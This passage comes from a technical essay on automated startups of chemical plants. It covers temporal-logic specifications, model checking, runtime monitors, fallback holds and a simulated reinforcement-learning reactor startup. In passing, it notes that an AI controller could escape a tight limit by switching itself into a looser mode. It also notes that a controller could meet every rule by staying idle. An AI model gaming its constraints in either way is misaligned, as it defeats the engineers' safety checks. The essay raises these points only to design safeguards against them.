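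Alarm and trip limits can change with the state too. Morgan describes a highly exothermic reaction that needed a high-temperature trip during production. Startup needed a higher trip temperature, along with a trip on the rate of change. The program also suppressed nuisance alarms, such as a low-level alarm on a tank that was still filling. In effect, each mode had its own envelope Eₘ, and the rate trip presumably restored some of the protection lost by raising the temperature limit.

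Changing the limits adds a failure mode in which a program in the wrong state applies the wrong trip. In Morgan's example, the plant's safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors and logic for emergency trips, switched the trips itself and reported the phase to the ordinary control system. ISA's standard covers the interface between the two systems but excludes procedures that run inside the safety system. An engineer who wants trips that vary by state therefore needs another source of rules for those procedures, which are the most critical part.

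### Results from plants

The clearest figures come from Chevron, which uses this kind of software but does not sell it. *Process Automation During Refinery Unit Transitions* (2011), a conference abstract, reports that automating feed switches at a Chevron unit that makes lubricant base oils made them 30% faster on average, about matching the best operator. Automation World's *Moving from State to State* (2014) adds that a manual switch took about 300 control-board moves over eight hours. The program makes about 3,000 moves and cuts the operator's workload by about 60%, though people still start some of the pumps. Chevron later extended the approach to a crude unit and a sulfur recovery unit, according to Automation World's *Start State-Based Control with Baby Steps*.

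Other results involve Exapilot, a product whose vendor, Yokogawa, has an interest in them. Yokogawa presents Evonik's acrylic acid plant as a customer story. Automation World reports that Evonik cut the time from startup to steady running by 30% and brought reactors on stream 70% faster. Yokogawa (2026) also credits Exapilot with shortening recovery after filter cleaning at a Sumitomo Chemical plant by "up to two hours", which is a best case, not an average.

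These figures all measure speed or workload, not accidents. The argument for safety is that software follows the procedure every time. Wray, a Bayer engineer who co-chaired the ISA-106 committee, automated a continuous plant's startup and shutdown in 2000. Wray's *Batch Process Automation Can Make Continuous Processes Run Better* cites an industry study in which about a third of incidents came from procedures that people had used incorrectly or not at all. Automation should help prevent those incidents, but it doesn't fix a procedure that is itself wrong, such as Superior's backwards shutdown procedure, which a program would probably have followed more consistently than the operator did.

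Debugging is also slow. According to Chevron's abstract, getting a program right often takes many cycles of running and correcting it, and companies often give up before then. Wray notes that a continuous plant changes state so rarely that some parts of the program get few trials. A simulator helps, but the real process can behave differently. A startup program may therefore not have to handle a real fault until years after it was written, which is a good reason to look for errors by some means other than running it.

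### Searching every reachable state

Model checking verifies control sequences by computer. *Automatic verification of sequential control systems using temporal logic* (Moon, Powers and colleagues, 1992) applied a method that Edmund Clarke and others had developed for computer chips to chemical plants. The engineer supplies a model of the process and its software, and rules written in temporal logic. The checker searches every state the model can reach. If a rule fails, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the rule. Moon and colleagues tried the method on a simple combustion system and an alarm acknowledgement system.

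Automated startup sequences are hard to verify because they can have so many states. A program with n yes-or-no variables has up to 2ⁿ states, so ten variables give up to 1,024 and 236 give up to about 10⁷¹. In *A Symbolic Model Verifier for Safe Chemical Process Sequential Control-Systems*, Moon and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that the number of states had limited the earlier method to small systems. They switched to a symbolic checker, which uses formulas to represent large sets of states instead of listing each state individually.

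Rawlings, Wassick and Ydstie, in *Application of Formal Verification and Falsification to Large-Scale Chemical Plant Automation Systems*, show the kind of error such a search can find. Their teaching example is a batch reactor that cycles through four modes: reset, heat, react and cool. The rule is that every mode must always remain reachable:

AG(EF reset ∧ EF heat ∧ EF react ∧ EF cool).

AG means "in every state the program can reach", and EF means "some possible future leads to". The program breaks the rule because it requires a flag showing that the reaction is complete to go from cooling back to reset, but sets that flag only in the react mode. Once the reactor is cooling, the flag is off, so the next batch can never begin. A test that started from reset and visited each mode once would have missed the fault, because the program can reach all four modes the first time round.

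Rawlings and colleagues then analysed two real batch units at Dow Chemical, which helped to fund the work. They wrote software that generates the model from the code of a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs such sequences. This avoids the errors of translating a program by hand, but the code must not contain internal loops or jumps. They tested whether any variable was stuck at one value and whether removing a piece of logic would change anything.

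| | Wash tank | Batch reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no variables | 236 | 752 |
| Operating modes | 22 | 53 |
| Average computing time per variable | 44 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Stuck variables found | 15 | 10 |
| Pieces of logic proved to have no effect | 44 | 50 |
| Pieces of logic proved to have an effect | 2 | 4 |
| Actual errors | 0 | 0 |

At those speeds, the whole analysis would take only about three hours for the wash tank and 12 for the reactor, but its coverage was limited. The method could handle only about 150 variables at a time, so Rawlings and colleagues replaced more distant parts of the program with inputs that could take any value. When they ran the test for unnecessary logic once per variable, it gave an answer for 46 of the 236 variables in the wash tank and 54 of the 752 in the reactor, and returned "unknown" for the rest.

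It is mildly reassuring that no errors were found in Dow's code, but the tests were general and required no knowledge of the chemistry. They cannot check whether a program purges a vessel before letting in fuel, because someone has to write that rule for the particular plant.

The model also contained only the program, with no temperatures or flows, and allowed any sensor readings in any order. A proof that something never happens is still safe to rely on, because the model allows everything the real plant could do and more. But the low-flow interlock at Martinez would presumably have passed any such check, because its logic was sound and the problem was that the meter was in the wrong place.

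A hybrid model combines the program's discrete steps with differential equations for the physics of the process. Engell and Stursberg describe using these models to verify safety logic and to find the best way through a large transition such as a startup. However, Rawlings and colleagues note that only a severely restricted class of hybrid systems has an algorithm that can always decide whether a given state is reachable. For other hybrid systems, no algorithm can do this in every case, however fast the computer.

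One way to avoid this problem is to search a simple model for procedures and then simulate them. In the 2019 thesis *Design Approach to Synthesize, Validate, and Evaluate Operating Procedures*, Zhang uses this method to generate startup procedures instead of checking existing ones. The model uses timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. The program UPPAAL searches for the shortest or quickest route from the initial state to the target, and each route becomes a candidate procedure. Zhang then runs the candidate in the commercial simulator Aspen Plus Dynamics to test whether it is physically safe and feasible. If every candidate fails, the engineer changes the rules and searches again. Zhang applied this method to the startup of a flash drum, a distillation column and a column that combines reaction with distillation.

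The simulation can reveal physical problems that the automata leave out, but each run follows one course of events, so it can show only that a procedure works under the conditions simulated. Each example also covers a single piece of equipment, whereas the air at Superior passed through several connected pieces.

### Accidents in which the automation was at fault

Accident records give some idea of how useful a proof about the program would be. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* covers 325 accidents up to 2012 that involved the part of an automated system between the sensors and the valves, which includes the controllers, programs, screens and control room staff. More than half the accidents happened outside normal operation. Programming flaws made up 20% of the root causes.

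The study's findings do not support manual control over automation. Missing or incomplete automation was the problem in 50 of the 325 accidents. Errors by control room staff accounted for 173 of the other 275, and hardware or software failures for 102. In most of the staff errors, operators responded late or not at all. When they failed to notice something, it was usually because the system did not show it to them.

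A companion study, BARPI's *Accidentologie des automatismes industriels* (2020), covers 326 accidents involving actuators, the devices that move valves or drive pumps. BARPI is the French bureau that runs the ARIA accident database. The table's last column is a judgment about six cases from the two studies.

| Accident | Fault | Could a search of the program find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia leak, 1994, one death | A programming fault signalled a valve opening when the controller reset | Yes, if the search includes resets |
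| Explosion, 1996, one death | Swapped hoses put a valve in the opposite position to the controller's logic | Only if the model allows for reversed valves |
| Nitrogen oxide release, 2002 | Bypassing the low-level alarm also bypassed the high one, and a flow meter misread | Yes for the alarms, no for the meter |
| Caustic soda leak, 2004 | Valves closed so fast that the surge damaged a pipe | Only with a model of the liquid |
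| Ammonia release, 2009 | A new control system lacked the required flow for a gas scrubber, which started at the minimum | Only if a rule states the flow |
| Refinery furnace fire after a restart | False level readings let a distillation tower overfill | No |

Two of the six cases were logic errors, the kind that model checking finds best. Preventing the others would have required better knowledge of the equipment. The ministry's study also cites a magazine's estimate that sensors and actuators cause about 90% of dangerous malfunctions in automated systems, and processing hardware less than 10%. Six selected cases cannot confirm that percentage, but they are consistent with it. Verifying the program is worthwhile, but it addresses the smaller part of the problem.

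### When the plant leaves the expected path

Morgan writes that any procedure that can be documented can be automated. Wray is more cautious about faults, because "you simply cannot anticipate everything" that may happen in an abnormal state. Both seem right, since an engineer can document the intended startup sequence but not every possible deviation from it.

A fixed sequence has some flexibility. Haugwitz and Hagander (2007) point out in *Analysis and design of startup control of a chemical plate reactor* that each transition condition is a form of feedback. If the reactor warms more slowly than expected, the program waits for it to reach the required temperature instead of moving on at a set time. This works when the plant follows the expected path ahead of or behind schedule, but not when the next condition can never be met.

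The sequence can then hold, hand over to an operator or shut down, and each response can fail. At a French biogas plant in March 2010, a bad connection at the end of a valve's travel disabled the automatic system that set up the valves. The plant kept producing gas, so pausing the program did not put the process on hold. The gas could no longer go to storage or to the flare, and 600 kilograms escaped through a safety valve while an operator went out to move the valves by hand.

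Handing control to an operator works only if the operator understands what is happening. The ministry's study cites research from 1997 in which operators noticed 40% of faults in automation that had been consistently reliable, and 70% in automation that had been erratic. A reliable startup program may therefore leave operators less ready to take over from it. When a French power station restarted, its staff used to make rounds for several days to check the machinery. Automating the restart gradually ended these rounds, and in October 2002 the oil in a turbine generator overheated for 12 hours without anyone noticing and caught fire.

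Returning control to the program is also awkward, because after an operator has moved valves by hand, the program has to determine which of its steps matches the state of the plant. Wray calls this problem resynchronizing. The day shift at Texas City had to work out the same thing from one vague line in a logbook.

This is the usual argument for a more adaptive controller, including a learned one. Such a controller could estimate the plant's condition from all the readings and choose a new route instead of stopping at the first condition that fails. Chevron's abstract lists malfunctioning equipment and inflexible programs among the drawbacks of existing automation, so users of fixed sequences recognize the need for more adaptive control.

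A model checker proves a rule for one particular program, so if the controller later adapts its responses, the proof no longer applies to it. Repeating the analysis after every change might be practical for a program with a few hundred yes-or-no variables, if each check takes a minute. A large neural network, however, has no such list of variables or named modes to search.

The reply is a strong argument against letting an adaptive controller replace the sequence logic, but a weaker one against letting it work through that logic. Rawlings and colleagues treat operators' commands as free inputs that may arrive in any order, so a proof that the program never opens two valves together holds for every possible series of commands. An AI controller could then learn and change without affecting the proof, provided it cannot bypass the logic, which is the same condition as for the Monaca interlock.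 Automation World describes a small version of this in gas turbine controls from the integrator RDI Controls. Operators can force individual outputs for testing, but the software prevents them from opening the upstream and downstream gas valves at the same time.

Supervisory control theory offers a systematic way to build such a layer. An algorithm takes a model and a rule and works out which commands to block. It blocks no more than the rule requires, so in theory the adaptive controller keeps as much freedom as safety allows. The computation faces the same growth in the number of states as model checking, and the result depends on the same sensors. Blocking commands also does little for a plant like the one that vented biogas, where the danger came from valves that failed to move.

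## Writing a startup specification for an AI controller

A layer of fixed logic can block dangerous commands from an adaptive controller, but engineers still have to write the rules for that layer. The example here is a specification for starting a distillation column, with invented figures. A real column would need many more rules.

### The column and its startup sequence

The column holds 150 m³ of liquid when full. Feed enters at 50 m³ an hour, and a level transmitter covers only the bottom 10 m³. A reboiler heats the liquid at the bottom, and a condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid. The heavy product leaves through an outlet valve at the bottom.

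The startup sequences in University of Waterloo's *operation safety* and Digital Refining's *Automated column start-ups* have the same main stages. Both bring the column to total reflux, where all the condensed vapour flows back into the column and no product leaves, before moving to continuous feed and product flows. However, Waterloo starts the condenser's cooling water before the heat, while Digital Refining lists heat first. The example follows Waterloo because vapour that cannot condense raises the pressure. The same order would be wrong for Kuraray's reactor, where cooling too early turned ethylene gas into liquid.

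The example also adds a flush, in which cold feed runs through the column and out to storage. This shows that the outlet line is open before anyone applies heat. The crew then stops the feed, closes the outlet and heats the feed left in the column.

| Mode | Feed | Heat | Bottom outlet | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill and flush | On | Off | Opens within ten minutes | Liquid below 40 °C, pressure 1.1 to 1.5 bar |
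| Heat-up | Off | Low | Closed | Temperature rise of at most 30 °C an hour, pressure 1.1 to 2.5 bar |
| Total reflux | Off | On | Closed | Pressure 1.8 to 2.5 bar |
| Running | On | On | Open | Pressure 1.8 to 2.5 bar, bottom temperature 110 to 130 °C |

The pressures are absolute, so 1.1 bar is slightly above atmospheric pressure and keeps air out.

### The rules in words and symbols

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) reviews the main versions. Linear temporal logic describes only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals, and signal temporal logic applies these to continuous readings such as pressure.

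The limits in the table use the operator G, which means "always". For heat-up, with P for pressure in bar and T for temperature, the rule is

G(mode = heat-up → (1.1 ≤ P ≤ 2.5 ∧ dT/dt ≤ 30 °C/h)).

Separate logic has to determine the mode from the valve positions, flows and completed steps. If the AI controller could set the mode itself, it could avoid a tight limit by switching to a mode with a looser one.

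The order rule is that there must be no heat before outflow is established. Let "out" mean that the outlet valve's position switch shows it open and at least 25 m³ an hour is leaving. Let "est" mean that out has been true for five minutes without a break. (The three-minute opening of the outlet at Texas City would not count.) The rule is then

¬heat W est.

W stands for "weak until". The heat stays off until est becomes true, and stays off for good if that never happens.

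The English sentence could also mean that heat requires outflow at the same moment, written as G(heat → out). That version would forbid total reflux, in which the heat is on and no product leaves, so the column could never start by this sequence. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a paper on translating English into temporal logic, calls natural language inherently ambiguous.

Next comes a deadline, outflow within ten minutes of feed. F means "eventually", and an interval after it sets the time allowed:

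G(feed starts → F[0,10 min] out).

This rule has a gap, because the outlet could open at minute nine and close at minute eleven. A better version is that the feed never runs for more than ten minutes at a stretch without outflow:

G F[0,10 min](out ∨ ¬feed).

Every ten-minute period must include a time when material is flowing out or the feed is off. The rewritten rule still applies if the outlet closes later, and the controller can also meet it by stopping the feed.

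Two rules cover forbidden valve combinations. The vent to the air and the feed valve must never be open together, which was the fault at Delaware City. The heat must never be on while the valve under the column's relief valve is shut, since that would repeat Geismar:

G(closed(vent) ∨ closed(feed valve))

G(heat → open(relief isolation valve)).

Here "closed" and "open" mean that a position switch confirms the valve's position. A moving valve is neither, so the logic has to wait until one valve has finished closing before it lets the other open.

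The fifth rule caps the liquid in the column at 20 m³ in every mode. If I₀ is the starting inventory, the inventory at time t is

I(t) = I₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (flow in − flow out) dτ, and the rule is G(I ≤ 20 m³).

The cap is higher than the 10 m³ that the transmitter covers, because the trays and the reflux drum also hold liquid once the column is boiling.

Finally, the controller must be able to reach a hold state from every step:

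AG(EF hold).

This has the same form as the batch reactor rule that Rawlings and colleagues checked. Yin and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that must always have an exit path to a safe region but need not take it. Linear temporal logic cannot express such rules, because its formulas apply to each course of events separately and these rules are about alternatives that the controller never takes.

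As written, the rule is too weak for a plant, because a plant could satisfy it even if the only route to a hold required a stuck valve to free itself. Engineers need a route that works whatever the plant does, within the faults the model allows. Each hold also needs a time limit, such as G(cold hold → F[0,24 h] ¬cold hold), since the Pascagoula column exploded after five weeks on standby.

### The inventory rule in numbers

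Suppose the column starts empty, the feed runs at 50 m³ an hour and nothing leaves.

| Time | Liquid in the column | Level reading | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.3 m³ | 83% | The rule on feed without outflow stops the feed |
| 12 minutes | 10 m³ | 100% | The level reading saturates |
| 24 minutes | 20 m³ | 100% | The inventory cap stops the feed, if it is still on |
| 3 hours | 150 m³ | 100% | The column is full |

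The level reading would look the same for the last two hours and 48 minutes. The cap acts in the first 12 minutes of that period, with more than two and a half hours to spare.

The cap is needed because the ten-minute rule, though it acts earlier, can be satisfied while the column is still filling. If 40 m³ an hour is leaving, for example, the rule is satisfied but the column gains 10 m³ an hour. The reading saturates after an hour, and the cap acts after two hours.

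The cap also tolerates some bad data. The faulty outlet meter at Texas City showed a flow of about 21.5% of the feed when little or nothing was leaving. The same error here would show a false outflow of 10.75 m³ an hour. The cap would act after about 31 minutes, when the column held 25.5 m³, over the limit but far from full.

Small meter errors cause more trouble over a long period because the integral adds them up. Suppose both true flows are 50 m³ an hour and each meter can be wrong by 2%, or 1 m³ an hour. If the feed meter reads low and the outlet meter reads high, the estimate falls behind the true inventory by 2 m³ an hour. After ten hours the error is 20 m³, which equals the whole cap. A column that already holds 12 m³ has 8 m³ of margin, so it could pass the cap after four hours without the estimate showing it. Errors in the other direction would stop a healthy startup unnecessarily.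 Averaging the readings doesn't help if the meters are consistently out of calibration.

One remedy is to apply the cap to the worst case instead of the estimate. If Î is the estimate and t₀ is the time in hours of the last independent check, the rule becomes

Î(t) + 2(t − t₀) ≤ 20 m³.

A check every two hours would use up at most 4 m³ of the allowance. Signal temporal logic also provides a measure of how far a reading is from breaking a rule, so the remaining margin could trigger an alarm well before the feed stops.

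The level transmitter is a poor choice for this check. The one at Texas City showed a falling level while the tower filled, so a program that reset the estimate whenever the reading was below 100% would have erased the evidence of the overfill. A gauge that measures the pressure difference between the bottom and top of the column would be better, because the weight of the liquid affects the reading however high the level is. Once the column is boiling, vapour passing through the trays adds to the pressure difference, so the check is most reliable while the column is cold.

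The calculation should use mass instead of volume. If the product is hot and 10% less dense than the feed, 50 m³ an hour of feed becomes about 55.6 m³ an hour of product. A volume balance would then show the column losing 5.6 m³ an hour when its contents were constant, which is nearly three times the combined error of the two meters. The cap limits volume, so the program has to convert the mass back to volume using the density of the hot liquid.

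### Turning history into an ordinary limit

Suppose two of these columns have identical readings, with the level at 60%, the heat on, and no feed or product flow. One crew flushed the outlet line before heating, but the other didn't, so a hand valve in its outlet line may be shut. The order rule accepts the flushed column and rejects the other. No fixed envelope over the readings can do this, because identical readings always produce the same result.

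One bit of memory is enough to separate them. Let q be 0 at the start and change to 1 when outflow is established. The order rule is then G(heat → q = 1), which compares present values like any other limit. Timers and totals work the same way. Let c be the number of minutes the feed has run without outflow, returning to zero whenever outflow occurs or the feed stops. The enlarged state is

z = (x, q, c, I),

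where x is the list of readings. The order, timing and inventory rules become limits on z: q = 1 whenever the heat is on, c ≤ 10 and I ≤ 20. The program that keeps q, c and I up to date is called a monitor.

The general theorem behind this covers "regular" safety rules, those for which a finite-state machine can recognise every sequence of events that breaks the rule. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen show that a system obeys such a rule exactly when the system and the machine, running together, always satisfy an ordinary condition on their combined state. A computer can therefore check the rule by searching the reachable states. Kfoury notes in *regular safety properties* that some safety rules are not regular. A continuous timer or total has infinitely many values, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It can still be part of z, but a search of the reachable states may never finish.

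The hold rule is different because it depends on what could happen next, which a record of the past does not contain. With a model of the plant, engineers can try to calculate the set R of states from which the controller can reach a hold. The rule is then that z must stay in R, which is again a limit on the state. State constraints are therefore sound in principle, but a fixed envelope that covers only the measured variables fails during startup.

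Software engineers already build monitors like this. *Spectra* (2019) describes a language for specifying controllers and gives the example of a forklift that must not lift cargo when it is already carrying some. The forklift has no sensor that detects whether it is loaded, so the specification defines this in terms of earlier observations. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) turns security rules for an operating system into small monitors that run in parallel, one for each part of the policy. Some record past events, and others track deadlines. Once an entry in the record of past events becomes true, it stays true. A plant's monitor would need to clear some entries, because an earlier flush is no longer good evidence after somebody has worked on the outlet line.

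The controller also needs access to the monitor's memory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) trained controllers by trial and error under safety rules that depended on history. A controller without a summary of that history could not fully comply with the rules. Likewise, if the column's AI controller received only x, it could not determine whether heating was allowed.

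The monitor's memory, in turn, holds only what the sensors and the crew have reported.

### What the world model must contain

Engineers can prove that the control logic follows some rules without modelling the plant, such as never commanding two valves open at the same time. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that rules about outcomes require a world model. For example, proving that liquid never reaches the top of the column requires a description of how the liquid behaves.

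That description is hard to write for a startup. *A pressure-driven, dynamic model for distillation columns with smooth reformulations* (Hoffmann, Weigert and colleagues, 2020) explains that startup models are scarce because vapour and liquid appear and disappear, trays fill up, and some streams begin only when the liquid reaches a certain height. Many earlier models switch equations at these points, which can make the calculation fail or need restarting. Hoffmann and colleagues replace the switches with smooth curves and simulate columns of 10 and 40 trays. Their model includes heat loss and "weeping", in which liquid drips through the holes in a tray because the vapour rises too slowly to hold it up.

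Even this unusually complete model simplifies physics that mattered at Texas City. It treats the volume of a given amount of liquid as constant and leaves out inert gas. These simplifications suit simulating flexible operation, the paper's purpose, but a proof about overfilling would have to include how the liquid expands as it warms and how the gas above it is compressed.

The world model must also include leakage through closed valves. Suppose the closed feed valve leaks 0.5% of the normal flow, or 0.25 m³ an hour. A cold column held at 8 m³ would then reach the 20 m³ cap after 48 hours, so the 24-hour limit on the cold hold gives a safety factor of two. If the model left out this leak, a verifier could approve a hold of any length.

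The specification also has to model the instruments. An ideal transmitter reads the smaller of the true inventory at the bottom and 10 m³. A reading of 100% then means 10 m³ or more, so a proof has to cover every inventory in that range. If the transmitter's reading can fall as the liquid gets hotter, as it could at Texas City, even a reading of 80% does not rule out an overfilled column.

Hand-operated valves and the people who turn them are harder to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. A worker asked to open a valve might open it, open the wrong one, or report it open when it is shut. But a very cautious model can make every proof fail. If the model allows for someone shutting the isolation valve under the relief valve at any time, no controller can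 guarantee protection from overpressure. Engineers would have to assume that the isolation valve is locked open, and somebody would have to check the lock before each startup. The crew can use the proof's assumptions as a checklist.

No model will be exactly right. In Dalrymple and colleagues' simple example, a model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a controller provably meets its specification over n steps in the model, it will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an eight-hour startup in one-minute steps, with ε at one in 10,000, this gives about 95%, so even a model this reliable could leave up to about one startup in 20 outside the guarantee.

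They therefore recommend checking during operation whether the model still fits. For the column, a program could compare the predicted and measured temperatures and pressures and switch to a fallback if they diverge. The tube temperatures at Martinez would have diverged from the predictions.

### What a monitor can enforce during the startup

A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can prevent the events that would break the rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. One of their examples bans logins for three time units after a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing logins. Another requires a delivery within three time units of a request. The monitor cannot enforce this because it can neither make the delivery nor stop time from passing.

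The two versions of the column's ten-minute rule differ in the same way. A monitor cannot enforce the version that demands outflow, because it cannot make liquid flow through a blocked outlet. It can enforce the version that limits feed without outflow, provided it can close the feed valve itself. A monitor that only approves or refuses commands could not stop the feed, which keeps running without any new command. The monitor must also act slightly early to allow for the time the valve takes to close.

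Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a requirement to respond within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety rule, unlike a requirement to respond "eventually". If the limit is ten minutes, anyone can see the violation once ten minutes have passed without a response, though being able to detect a violation doesn't mean being able to prevent it.

Hand-operated valves further limit what a monitor can enforce. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) shows that a monitor can enforce a rule such as "no send after read" only if it can control or delete every action that might break the rule. If a worker can open the column's vent by hand, the monitor cannot prevent the vent and feed valve from being open together briefly. It can only close the feed valve quickly, and engineers must show beforehand that the brief overlap is harmless.

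| Rule | What the monitor can do | What engineers must prove beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for each mode | Reduce heat or feed near a limit | The reduction takes effect before the limit |
| No heat before outflow | Refuse the command to start heating | A refusal never leaves the column stuck in a dangerous state |
| No feed for ten minutes without outflow | Close the feed valve | The valve closes in time |
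| Valve combinations | Refuse commands to powered valves and react to hand-operated ones | Any brief overlap is harmless |
| Inventory cap | Close the feed valve at the worst-case estimate | The error allowance is large enough |
| A reachable hold | Warn that the column is close to the edge of R | R is correct for every fault in the model |

The hold rule depends most on proof, because by the time a monitor detects the loss of the last escape route, it is too late to act. It is also the hardest rule to prove, since the proof involves the whole plant model, but the work can be split up. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving a system for a limited time and moving it to a safe mode if it has not passed verification again before the approval expires. The column's hold states would be natural places to repeat the verification. Before the column leaves one, the verifier would need to check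 only the route to the next hold state and the ways back.

### Objections to the specification

Written procedures can be wrong, as Superior's was, and an exact translation into a specification would keep the mistake. The best protection is to write rules about the hazard, such as "air and hydrocarbons never meet", and test the procedure against them in the world model.

Formal checking can also uncover outdated requirements. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (2025) describes a case at the Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands. The verification team had to check that certain pumps would stay off if a retaining wall was out of position. The software did not satisfy this rule, and the team could not find a valid version of it. After some discussion, they learned that the rule came from an earlier specification and described a function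 no longer in use. The check revealed the conflict between the rule and the software, but people had to work out which was right. If a procedure and the world model contain the same mistake, checking one against the other will not reveal it.

A strict order of steps can block a recovery. Suppose the column is at total reflux when the monitor restarts after a power dip and loses its record of the flush. It now has q = 0 with the heat on, which breaks the order rule. Cutting the heat would satisfy the rule, but the University of Waterloo warns that a sudden loss of heat can pull the column's pressure below atmospheric and let air in while the chemicals are still hot. The order rule should therefore block only the command to start heating, and never turn off heat that is already on. The monitor should also keep its memory through a power failure.

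Other conflicts, like those at Texas City and Kuraray, call for ranking the rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" for self-driving cars, in which some rules take priority over others. For the column, limits that prevent a release or keep air out would rank above the order of steps, and both would rank above limits on flaring. But a controller could then break a minor rule whenever it predicted a threat to a major one. The monitor should allow this only when no available action satisfies both rules, and should record each case for the engineers to review.

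A controller could also satisfy every rule by leaving the column idle. Adding "F running" would require it to finish startup eventually, but without a time limit it could still wait for years. A firm deadline would be worse, because it would penalize the controller for pausing when something looked wrong.

It is better to treat speed as a goal ranked below all the safety rules, and to prove separately that the rules leave a way to finish. The second condition is AG(EF running). *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) calls such a system "non-blocking", meaning that it can always reach a target state from any state it can get into. The proof doesn't force the controller to start the column, but it shows that a controller that never starts it is choosing poorly, because the rules allow it to start. Once the feed is on, doing nothing soon breaks the ten-minute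 rule.

### Choosing a fallback for each situation

The most serious objection is that no fallback is safe in every situation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that switching off a controller may be unsafe, as it would be in a moving car, and call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the equipment to a safe state. In a plant, the backup must be able to determine which state is safe in the current situation.

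| Situation | Fallback | Danger of the obvious alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a cold column | Close the feed valve and hold for up to 24 hours | Waiting with the feed on overfills the column |
| Total reflux, controller fails | Stay at total reflux on reduced heat | Cutting the heat suddenly can draw in air |
| Total reflux, cooling fails | Cut the heat and add nitrogen as the pressure falls | Staying at total reflux raises the pressure |
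| Running, outlet blocks | Close the feed valve and return to total reflux | Continuing to feed overfills the column |

The two middle rows start from the same mode but need opposite actions on the heat, so a fallback based only on the mode would be wrong in one of them.

Total reflux is also not an option for every tower. *Distillation Tower Startup Following a Plant Revamp with Focus on Reboiler Operation*, a conference abstract, explains that many towers can run steadily at low feed rates if operators increase the internal circulation of vapour and liquid. Others, such as demethanizer pre-strippers in ethylene plants, cannot, and their reboilers may stall. The specification therefore needs a separate list of holds for each tower.

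Gandhi and Mhaskar's *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems* gives a precise test for such a list. The method is for a running process that loses a valve or other actuator and must wait somewhere for the repair. A waiting point is suitable if the remaining controls can bring the process there from its state at the moment of failure and the normal controls can return it to production afterwards. Engineers can calculate the possible waiting points, and the region from which each is reachable, before any fault occurs. During operation, the controller only has to check which of those regions contain the present state. If several do, it can choose the waiting point with the lowest total cost of getting there, waiting and returning.

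For a startup, the second condition would be that the controller can return to the interrupted step or go on to the next. But the method assumes that the controller can measure the complete state, and in the example column it can't once the liquid passes 10 m³. The controller would have to check every inventory consistent with its estimate, and a hold would qualify only if the controller could reach it from all of them.

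Gandhi and Mhaskar also assume that a failed actuator moves to a known position, such as fully open for a coolant valve or fully closed for a steam valve. If the column's steam valve sticks halfway, the prepared list may contain no suitable hold. Engineers could calculate more cases, or install a second valve that can shut off the steam without the first. A sudden loss of heat would still be unsafe, so the nitrogen supply would have to be ready before the controller closed the second valve.

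## AI controllers tested during transitions

Researchers have used AI controllers to start up a simulated reactor. In working plants, the published deployments mostly keep a running unit steady. The closest to a transition is at a refinery in Kawasaki, Japan, where software steadies a distillation unit while the refinery switches from one crude oil to another. None of the companies involved says that its AI starts up or shuts down a unit.

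### A simulated reactor startup

The most detailed test comes from Imperial College London and Shell, in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025). The test used a simulated one-cubic-metre stirred reactor that turns a monomer into a polymer. A chemical called an initiator starts the reaction, which gives off heat and runs away at about 365 K. The controller could change the initiator feed and the cooling jacket temperature every half hour. It received noisy readings of the reactor temperature and of the monomer and polymer concentrations, but no reading of the amount of initiator in the reactor, which affects how easily the reaction runs away.

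In the startup task, the controller had 100 hours to raise the polymer concentration from 0 to 100 kg/m³ while holding the reactor at 350 K. The other two tasks were grade changes, one to a higher temperature and lower polymer concentration, and one back.

The controllers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. The software normally learns by experimenting, which no company would allow on a real reactor, so Durkin and colleagues used an offline version that learns only from records. They made the records by running each task 100 times with randomly tuned conventional control loops. Some loops responded too weakly to reach the target in time, and others responded strongly enough to risk a runaway.

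The reward included a safety penalty of 1,000 points for a runaway. The formula applies it when the temperature error falls below −50 degrees, which presumably means the reactor is more than 50 degrees hotter than its target. In the startup, that threshold would be 400 K, well above the temperature at which the runaway begins.

A second program corrected each action before the reactor received it. This program only reduces the predicted distance from the temperature and polymer targets and has no runaway limit, although the paper calls it a safety layer. In one grade change, it made a sluggish controller faster but caused some overshoot. Durkin and colleagues note that the same method could also count violations of pressure or temperature limits.

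The table gives mean scores, where 0 is the worst run in the conventional records and 100 is the best.

| Controller | Startup | Grade change to 355 K | Grade change back to 350 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional loops, random tuning | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitation of the records | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
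| Reinforcement learning with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

Reinforcement learning easily beat the average conventional run, but on average it did slightly worse than the best one. The best run is the fairer comparison because an engineer would tune a control loop carefully instead of at random. In the startup, the correction lowered the mean score but raised the worst from 72.7 to 81.1, which most plants would probably accept. The scores do not count violations or show how close the reactor came to 365 K.

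The simulated startup is also narrow. It begins with the reactor full and at its working temperature, with only the initiator missing. Filling, purging and lining up valves, the steps that went wrong at Texas City, Delaware City and Monaca, would all come earlier.

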